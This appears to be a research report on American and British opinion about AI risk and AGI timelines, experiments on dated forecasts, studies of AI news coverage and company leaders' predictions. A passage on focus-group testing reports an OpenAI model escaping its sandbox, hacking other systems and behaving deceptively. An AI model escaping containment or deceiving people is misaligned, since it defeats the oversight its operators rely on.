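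None of these questions includes a date, and people can agree with the ones about survival even if they think the risk is small. "Could potentially threaten" is true of anything with a small chance of happening, and someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned". Dupont and colleagues asked British respondents for a number, and the answers showed less alarm. About half put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a hundred years below 1 in 100, although 21% put it at 10% or more. That was in 2023, and opinion may have changed since.

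Even questions about whether extinction is likely get very different answers. In the poll that Android Central reported, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The first poll covered all adults and the second only voters, but that is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap. People probably don't have a settled probability, so their answers depend heavily on the options they are given.

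The press often made the results sound more alarming. In Politico's online poll, 37% of respondents called the risk significant or almost certain, and another 26% called it moderate. The Express Tribune wrote in its headline that a majority "see risk". Common Dreams described the same answers as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) used a stronger word in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That majority includes the respondents who called the risk moderate, who were not necessarily terrified.

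The Korean headline about CNN's poll similarly broadened the result. It says that nine in ten Americans feel more worry than anticipation about AI, but the 88% was for the narrower question about AI surpassing human intelligence. The figure for the rapid growth of AI in general was three-quarters, according to The Yeshiva World's *CNN Poll Finds Americans Deeply Wary Of AI* (2026). The two articles also report another result differently. The Yeshiva World reports that 48% of Americans say AI is already hurting their personal finances, while 김 reports that 48% think it will.

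### Too fast, but compared with what?

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the industry's warnings that autumn. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in October. A YouGov (2026) poll found 71% in May. The figure in the 2023 AIMS survey was 49%, so opinion seems to have shifted over three years, though the wording varied. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure and only 19% thought the pace was about right, compared with 27% in AP-NORC's. Some people who say "about right" may have no opinion.

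In AP-NORC's poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" are judging what is good for society, not forecasting, and their reasons may be concerns about data centres or homework. Whether progress has surprised people is a better clue to their timelines. *THE AGE OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2026), a March release from Quinnipiac University, found that a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. In Britain three years earlier, 38% said the same and only 8% said progress was slower than expected. People surprised by the speed had expected slower progress, which fits the late dates that LEAP's members of the public gave for the eight-hour task.

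It is harder to tell how much the worry matters to people. In Jain's survey only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and even among those who thought extinction was likely, most did not name it. Yet nearly two-thirds of registered voters told CNN in September that AI and data centres would be a very or extremely important factor in their vote for Congress. Some opinions may have changed over the summer, but the questions also differ. A voter can call any number of issues very important but can choose only two as the most important. CNN's question also included data centres, which people may oppose for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

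### Do people trust the forecasters?

Most Americans do not trust the company leaders behind the best-known predictions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all, and only 3% had a lot. CBS News (2026) had found in May that most people thought AI companies wanted to make tasks easier (68%) and advance science and medicine (71%), but also that they wanted to gain more power for themselves and replace human workers (78% each).

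The attitude extends beyond chief executives. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide how such AI develops, they ranked international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies above the companies. This is only weak evidence that people might believe a researcher's forecast more readily than an executive's, since the question was about who should make decisions.

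None of these polls measured whether people think predictions about when AGI will arrive are exaggerated, or whether they trust superforecasters or surveys of researchers to get the date right.

Politico's pollsters asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half of respondents said the leaders believed this, and 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. So the suspicion that critics such as Gebru and Bender express about the industry is a minority view, at least for warnings of catastrophe. But someone who thinks Sam Altman believes what he says about extinction may still ignore the dates he predicts. People may also be more suspicious of promises than of warnings, because an alarming forecast seems a strange way to sell a product.

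Other results measure doubts about AI that are not specifically about timelines. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, allowing them to choose several feelings, 54% chose "cautious" and 38% chose "skeptical". Choosing "skeptical" could mean that they doubted the technology worked, doubted it would do any good, or distrusted the people selling it. 95.5 WSB's *New poll reveals Americans’ feelings about AI* (2026) reports that only a third of respondents thought AI would make everyday tasks easier. Someone who doubts this industry promise could still expect AI to automate scientific research by 2028.

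Everyday experience may explain some of the doubt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that most people find AI only modestly useful, "a more clever Google search", while many of the people building it fear it could destroy humanity. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to look things up has little reason to think superintelligence is near, and may struggle to take its maker's warnings seriously.

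The communications firm Engagious (2026) tested messages in favour of AI regulation. It tried to persuade people to worry about catastrophic risks by citing other people's warnings, and concluded that this did not make a plausible case. The same people supported all six of the regulations it described, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

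## Does a forecast date change minds?

Polls cannot show whether hearing a forecast changes what people think, because those who hear a lot of forecasts may have been more worried to begin with. In a survey experiment, researchers choose at random who reads which text, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. Political scientists Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, ran one in March 2024 to test whether people worry more about AI when the predicted date is closer.

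### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read short texts in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace a wide range of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that "transformative AI" would threaten jobs by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. The fourth group, the control, received no date.

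According to UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including limits on automation, retraining for workers and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

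The experiment drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people picture distant events vaguely and near ones in concrete detail. A near threat should therefore feel more real, so people given a forecast date of 2026 should worry more than people given 2060 and be more eager for the government to act.

Shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for the policies, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's journal article, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. People who read a forecast also expected automation somewhat sooner. When each group was considered separately, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing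 jobs, which is roughly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The abstract gives no effect sizes, and the press release only calls the changes "slight" or "modest". The sample size does give some idea of what the experiment could detect. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such groups is

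1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points. Comparing all 1,830 people who read a forecast with the control group reduces the margin to about 4.6 points, which helps to explain how the pooled effect could be significant when most of the separate ones were not. Rating scales and statistical adjustments would change these figures a little. Even so, if a nearer date really did raise worry by three or four points, an experiment of this size would usually miss it. A large effect of the date is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

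### Why a nearer date might make no difference

The most obvious explanation is that people did not believe the early date. Menon and Zhang suspect that 2060 seemed more credible than imminent disruption. Participants could also have believed the technology would arrive in 2026 but expected employers to take years to use it.

Participants' own estimates of when automation would come hardly changed. If people in the 2026 group still privately expected it to come decades later, the experiment measured how people respond when researchers tell them that a threat is near, rather than how they respond when they believe it. The theory concerns threats that people think are near, so the experiment would then be a limited test of it.

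Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that early dates are hard to believe because people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts that depend on it feel unrealistic. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. In this case, people hardly needed a bias to doubt the prediction that AI would threaten the jobs of nurses and teachers in less than three years. With 2026 nearly over, schools and hospitals still employ them.

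Fatalism is another possible explanation. People who believe that job losses are coming and that nobody can prevent them might worry more without wanting new policies, and the pooled results fit this pattern. In research unrelated to AI, Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, found that people with an apocalyptic outlook were less motivated to vote and took less part in other political activities. But fatalism does not explain why people told 2026 were no more worried than people told 2060. A more ordinary explanation for the policy result is that someone can worry about unemployment and still think a universal basic income is a bad idea.

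The text may also have been too weak to make participants remember the date. Reading a forecast did raise concern, but a participant who skims a paragraph may remember that AI threatens jobs and forget the year. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the question was about worry over job loss within the next decade. Taken literally, a forecast of 2060 is reassuring about that period, yet the 2060 group was the one whose worry clearly rose. Those participants seem to have reacted to the subject rather than the date.

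Menon and Zhang themselves stress a fourth explanation, that people had already made up their minds, and call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Zhang reported a similar result in a 2022 paper subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences". GovAI's *Trend across time*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, combines new survey answers with older ones and concludes that Americans do not expect labour market disruption to increase over time. By March 2024 ChatGPT had been available for 16 months, so even the control group had probably heard many predictions about AI and jobs.

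Stubborn beliefs can still change over a longer period. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports, from a June 2026 survey, that worry about job loss is rising. Two years of news and of using AI at work may change beliefs that reading one paragraph cannot.

The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right. Participants were assigned texts at random, so comparing the three dated groups with one another isolates the effect of the year. The comparison with the control group is harder to interpret, because the texts contained a list of threatened professions as well as a date. A group that read the same list without a year would have shown how much of the extra concern came from the subject alone. To tell disbelief from inattention, researchers would have to ask participants whether they remembered the year and whether they found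 it plausible. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test the credibility of the forecasts, and that a single survey cannot track how people's views change.

### How "generally" became "deaf ears"

The abstract qualifies the finding with the word "generally" and mentions that reading a forecast did raise concern. The headline of the university's press release left out both points and said that people are not worried about AI taking their jobs, even after hearing that it might do so soon. But the experiment tested whether a forecast changed how worried people were, not whether they were worried. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

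The press release is also inconsistent. UC Merced first reports that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later reports that people told that breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant dates. A picture caption refers to "surveyed workers" and an "AI-takeover timeline", although the participants were adults in general and nobody asked them about AI taking over.

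ScienceBlog goes further still, claiming in its headline that warnings about AI taking jobs fell on deaf ears. But people who read the warnings were more concerned than the control group. ScienceBlog also wrote that the 2060 forecast generated more worry than the 2026 one, which does not follow from the press release. The release reports only that the 2060 group was the one with a significant increase.

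Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2060 text raised worry by 6 points and the 2026 text by 4, with a margin of error of 5.6 points on each comparison. Only the first increase would be statistically significant. But the 2-point gap between the two texts could easily be chance, so we couldn't conclude that the later date was more worrying.

The rest of ScienceBlog's article is more careful than its headline. It gives the sample size and the month, describes the study's limitations and leaves open whether the public's reaction is "informed skepticism or dangerous complacency". Someone who saw only the headline would have thought the study showed that Americans ignore warnings about AI, but Menon and Zhang did not find that.

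### Texts that did change answers

In other experiments, reading a single text changed people's answers about AI, so opinions cannot be completely fixed. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Some participants read one of three versions of a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group read none. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The third version combined the two.

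In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer.

These participants may have changed their views more than Menon and Zhang's because the statements argued for a policy, while Menon and Zhang's texts only made a prediction. Battiston and colleagues also had a sample almost five times as large, so they could detect an effect of 2.6 points that Menon and Zhang would probably have missed.

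The participants knew rather little about the technology. Only 24% of the control group picked the correct answer, that language models work by prediction, from three options. Participants responded more to the statement, positive or negative, that opposed their initial attitude to the technology. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cling to their existing views.

But changing an opinion did not lead to more political action. Battiston and colleagues offered participants three real petitions on Change.org, one for each point of view. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign anything. Surveys that ask whether people support a policy after reading about AI may therefore overstate how much they would act on that support.

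There is also some evidence that longer texts change people's views more. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned Americans before and after they read a packet of articles (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "how they think", affects readers' views, and found little or no difference. But the views of a separate group of 97 people shifted substantially after they read excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI, including a warning that it may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

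All the participants whose answers counted had answered at least seven of nine questions correctly on a reading test, so they had certainly taken in the text. That fits the suspicion that Menon and Zhang's vignettes were too slight for readers to notice the year. But the alarming packet did not come in dated and undated versions, so it cannot show what a date adds. People who have just read three frightening articles at a researcher's request may also give the answers they think the researcher wants, and Hou and colleagues measured only the immediate effect.

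### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

People who think AI's present harms deserve more attention often argue that predictions of catastrophe distract from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

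The extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The evidence on distraction is slightly more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, reading extinction headlines led people to rate AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the effect critics fear. That drop fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The larger third experiment showed no such drop. On balance, the results count against the idea that reading about extinction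 makes individuals care less about bias or misinformation.

They provide much less evidence about institutions. Editors have limited space and governments have limited budgets, so stories about extinction could crowd out other subjects even if no reader became less concerned about those subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result and treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

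### Which warnings people find persuasive

Messages about existential risk scored lowest on average when Trippenbach and colleagues tested warnings on six themes with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey used 18 messages, three on each theme: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs ranked first, and children also scored well. Existential risk came last or second-last with most groups of the public, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

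This method only ranks the messages, and one that comes last can still persuade people. Every group saw messages, so the test cannot show whether any of the 18 changed anyone's mind. The conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public therefore goes too far, particularly as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did raise concern about catastrophe. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

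Who gives the warning may also matter. In July and August 2026, Engagious had focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women register their reactions as they listened to scripts designed to win support for AI safety rules. The firm's summary does not name a client. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

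Between the two rounds, more details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the chief executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect": catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible.

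The result may mean that people trust events more than predictions, but these were focus groups, not a randomised experiment, and Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time that could have helped. For instance, the new version admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction and dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber.

Participants were no easier to convince of AI's benefits. When Engagious showed them an optimistic script, they did not believe many of its claims about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy.

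## What studies of AI news coverage find

Researchers disagree about how newspapers cover AI. Some find that journalists follow the AI industry's lead and repeat its claims, while others find that the leading papers are fairly cautious.

### The case that journalists follow the industry

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, concluded in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often accept claims about what AI can do, or might do in future, at face value. He wrote that research mostly contradicts a common complaint in the technology industry that the press is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots.

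Some of Nielsen's evidence came from a study he co-wrote, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Nielsen also cited a Canadian study that found very few critical voices, and a review of 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic subject.

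The 60% figure measures what prompted the articles, and an article prompted by a product launch can still criticise the product. But Brennen, Howard and Nielsen also read the articles closely and concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims.

Nielsen acknowledged that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). The early work he cited on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. His case is therefore strongest for the years around 2018, when few newspapers were reporting predictions of when AGI would arrive.

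### Caution in three American newspapers

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found little hype in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The 208 articles they studied dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph and appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated, who was quoted and whether the language was grandiose. The students generally agreed when they coded the same articles.

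Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The papers differed considerably.

| Newspaper | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |

The Journal supplied almost half the sample, which explains most of the positive balance. If each paper were given equal weight, benefits would lead by only about 42% to 40%.

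Few articles used grandiose language, and those that did usually limited it to a sentence or two connected with someone from the industry. More articles described AI as falling short of earlier promises. In June 2022 the Journal reported researchers' view that it was "now time to reset expectations". The researchers may have been right that companies were exaggerating, but it was a poor time to lower expectations of AI, because ChatGPT came out five months later.

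AI timelines hardly appear in this sample. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and journalists who used them tended to be critical of the idea. Only five articles mentioned the fear of massive job losses. The study is good evidence of how three papers covered AI products in a quiet year, but little evidence of how they would treat a forecast of AGI by 2027.

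The tone of articles depended heavily on whom they quoted. Of those that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 46% of those that also quoted other people and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they were working on the system.

Developers praise their own work, but that may not explain the whole gap. Reporters call the developer when covering a launch and someone else when covering police surveillance, and articles on those two topics would probably differ in tone whoever was quoted. Journalists can also add criticisms of their own, which is why 38% of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised drawbacks. At the Journal the figure was 7%.

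These results support Nielsen more than the study's overall conclusion suggests. Three-quarters of the 208 articles quoted someone from a company, and only eight quoted an activist. Industry sources were the most common even in newspapers that were fairly sober about AI. Nielsen seems to be right about whom journalists talk to, but journalists at these newspapers did not simply believe what they were told.

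### Inevitable, but nobody knows how

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first ten months. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the coverage showed fascination with ChatGPT but also a good deal of tension and uncertainty about where AI was heading.

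The idea that AI will change society whether people like it or not, but that nobody knows how, recurs in all three newspapers. Magalhães and Smit call this "open-ended technological inevitability". All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change, comparisons that take AI's huge impact for granted but leave the outcome open.

They also propose "mediated technological drama" as a better description of the coverage than "hype". In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power over AI, and journalists take part in the struggle as well as reporting on it.

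Magalhães does not think this excuses journalists. He argues that they served the interests of Big Tech by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. An article that presents AI as inevitable can doubt every predicted date for AGI and still leave readers thinking that only the date is in question. In the conference paper *Expecting AGI*, Watters similarly writes that American national newspapers present AGI as an "urgent and inevitable prospect". Whether that is a fault depends on whether anyone could stop AGI, which can't be determined by analysing newspapers.

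Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, also studied Folha and judged it more harshly. He analysed 104 articles from Folha and another Brazilian daily, O Globo, and found them superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. The two verdicts differ less than they seem to, because a newspaper can print dramatic articles about the dangers of AI without quoting anyone who doubts that the technology is so powerful.

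Some journalists complain instead that the press is underplaying AGI. One contributor to Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism, fears a repeat of how the press underplayed climate change after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about it in 1988. But journalists who neglected climate change were failing to report a scientific consensus, and AI researchers have no comparable consensus about when AGI will arrive.

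### One word for chatbots and AGI

Kaiser, in *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, examined American news coverage from November 2020 to November 2023 and found that journalists typically wrote just "AI", whether the subject was a chatbot or AGI. He argued that, after decades of science fiction, readers imagine something close to AGI even when they are reading about a chatbot. In his view, this vagueness misinforms readers and lets companies define "AI" to suit themselves.

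Kaiser's evidence shows which words journalists used, but not what readers imagined. He also pointed out that only 18% of Americans had used a system like ChatGPT, while more than half were concerned about AI. People can reasonably worry about a technology they have never used, so these figures do not show confusion. The British poll, in which more than a quarter of respondents likened AI's intelligence to a human adult's, is better evidence of confusion.

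Kaiser wanted journalists to write "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) instead. The advice was sensible in 2023 but works less well now that some people call generative models AGI. Naming the specific ability, such as writing code or running a laboratory, would be clearer.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) observe in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* that the media have used "AGI" to mean a futuristic superintelligence, because "AI" has come to cover even simple single-purpose programs. Readers may therefore mistake a forecast of AGI for a forecast of superintelligence.

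Readers can also pick up the idea of AGI without seeing the term. In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen describe a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" in British news. They mean that articles about many separate tools together create the expectation of a technology that can solve nearly any problem.

### Why the findings differ

Two larger studies used software to judge tone, and their results appear to conflict. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI, published by twelve English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found that 5.1%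 were negative and 18.3% were positive.

A headline's tone can differ from its article's. A headline such as "Nvidia unveils new chip" is neutral even if the article beneath it is scathing. In the headline study, more than three-quarters of the headlines were neutral. The study also included a lot of news about shares and market growth, which tends to be positive.

North American newspapers are more negative about AI than newspapers elsewhere, but they are also negative about other subjects. Piper and Pearman checked 4,000 articles that matched their search terms but weren't mainly about AI. In North America, 41% of these were negative, a higher share than among articles about AI. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary message, such as a warning about risk or greed, but the gap shrank to 5 points after adjusting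 for the region's more negative tone. Much of the caution in North American coverage of AI therefore seems to reflect how the region's newspapers write about most things.

| Study | Outlets | Period | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Industry-Led Debate* | Six in Britain | Eight months, published 2018 | Subjects and sources |
| University of Manchester | One each in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | June 2020 to September 2023 | Recurring ideas |
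| Vicsek and colleagues | Three in the US | July 2021 to June 2022 | Benefits, costs and sources in whole articles |
| Piper and Pearman | Twelve in four regions | January 2022 to September 2024 | Tone and moral of whole articles |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | Many | August 2024 to July 2025 | Headlines only |

The table can't establish a trend over time because the studies also differ in the outlets they cover and the methods they use. They also use "hype" in different senses. Vicsek and colleagues require both grandiose optimism and rising coverage, while Nielsen applies the term to journalism that takes companies at their word. A calm article that repeats a company's account of its new product would be hype in Nielsen's sense but not in theirs.

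All these studies also give each article or headline equal weight, although some are read far more than others. In 2023 Steve Rose, a Guardian journalist, said that the newspaper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as its article on best cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose a newspaper publishes nine measured articles and one alarming one, which gets five times as many readers as each of the others. The alarming article is then 10% of the coverage but accounts for 5 out of 14 readings, or 36%. A critic who remembers that widely shared article would call the coverage a panic, even though a researcher counting articles would call it measured.

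### How a forecast reaches the headlines

The best evidence is on the first stage of selection, the choice of whom to quote. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the academics received none. Academics with ties to industry made up 16% of the group and received 18% of the academic citations but 65% of the news mentions. How often an academic was cited by other researchers was not significantly related to how often the press mentioned them.

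This does not prove that working for a company gets an academic into the news, since companies also hire people who are already famous. But journalists told Brennen and colleagues that they were short of time, that they went back to people who had given them good quotes before, and that companies' press offices contacted them constantly. One estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. The data end in 2019, though the habit is easy to recognise in later reporting, such as Ezra Klein's account of what AI insiders were telling him.

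News outlets then choose which of a forecaster's numbers to put in the headline. Journalists at tabloids and online outlets told Brennen and colleagues that they had to meet traffic targets, and alarming articles can attract very large audiences. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, collects examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, including the Guardian's figures and an essay on "God-like AI" that was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Weiss-Blatt is a fierce critic of groups that warn about AI risk, and her examples leave out alarming articles that few people read.

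One can infer from these studies that editors prefer the most dramatic date a forecaster offers, but none of the studies compared forecasts with the headlines about them. Time's cover line about immortality in 2045 fits this inference. The most dramatic date need not be the earliest, however. In January 2026, outlets covered a later date, reporting that the *AI 2027* scenario had been "delayed".

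Some journalists interviewed by Brennen and colleagues admitted reusing quotes from other articles or press releases, and a British tabloid reporter called this "bridging the line with stealing". Someone who makes a striking prediction to one newspaper may therefore be quoted in several others without speaking to them.

News agencies also sell the same report to many outlets, and some publishers let others reprint their work. For example, the journalism organisation iMEdD republished an article from The Conversation (2026) about how misleading metaphors feed AI hype. A faithful reprint at least keeps the original's qualifications. Any estimate of how much agency reports and reprints increase coverage of AI forecasts is again an inference.

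Content studies are badly suited to measuring how widely articles are copied, because researchers usually remove the copies before they start. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found 921,057 links to articles that mentioned AI in six countries. They kept only the 178,172 from a list of recognised news sites, partly to exclude aggregators and press-release services. The filter also removed any original reporting by sites that were not on the list, so the difference between the two figures is not a count of copies. Removing copies makes sense for a study of what journalists write, but it leaves out articles that readers still see.

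Finally, writers who retell research drop its qualifications, and they have done so with studies on both sides of the argument about hype. The 2018 British study found that coverage "frequently" amplified companies' claims. The European Journalism Observatory retold it under a heading that called AI news "Really Just Marketing For The Tech Industry". Vicsek and colleagues counted benefits and costs in 208 newspaper articles and argued that expectations can influence investment and regulation. The Geek retold this in *Media Hype and Media Backlash Shape AI’s Future*, and its headline added "Almost as Much as the Technology Itself", a comparison Vicsek and colleagues never made. These cases, like the retellings of Menon and Zhang's experiment, show that qualifications get lost but not how often.

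### Whether readers believe it

Counting articles cannot show whether the coverage was accurate or whether it changed readers' minds. If 71% of a group of articles emphasise benefits, that is a bias only if the products were worse than the articles suggested, and the coders did not test the products. Experiments can test how a single text affects readers, but not how months of ordinary news affect them.

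Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, examined whether news coverage affected Dutch people's views of ChatGPT. They surveyed a panel several times after the chatbot's launch, asking about news exposure and views of ChatGPT. They linked the answers to 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. The public quickly learned that ChatGPT existed, but neither the articles nor the respondents showed clear signs of a panic. Exposure to the news did not affect how people thought ChatGPT would change society.

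This is better evidence about belief than any count of frames, and it should make critics of the press less sure that newspaper hype spreads to readers. However, someone who regularly reads a newspaper may skip its articles about ChatGPT, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The survey also covered only one product in one country for less than a year, and its questions were about ChatGPT's impact rather than the date of AGI.

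Coverage could also matter without changing public opinion. Vicsek and colleagues think prestigious newspapers are important partly because decision-makers read them. If a report of imminent AGI persuades a few investors or ministers, it could affect how much money goes into AI or how governments regulate it, and a survey of the general public would not detect this effect.

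## Dated predictions by company leaders

The heads of AI companies make many of the predictions that reach the headlines, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Judging these predictions requires the speaker's exact words, because critics and headline writers often remember a simpler claim than the one the speaker made.

### Elon Musk and the end of next year

In May 2022 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that he expected AGI by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has since become perhaps the most persistent critic of such forecasts.

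On 8 April 2024 Musk brought the date forward by several years. In an interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He also expected AI to exceed all humans combined in five years. Asked about AGI, he gave a slightly longer timeframe, "probably next year, within two years", according to BusinessLive (2024). The Irish Times (2024) reported that his forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up.

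The next day, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged Musk to a bet on the 2025 date. Marcus had offered $1 million and an investor had raised the offer to $10 million, but Musk did not reply.

| Date of prediction | What AI would be | When |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI | By 2029 |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one person | Around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
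| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
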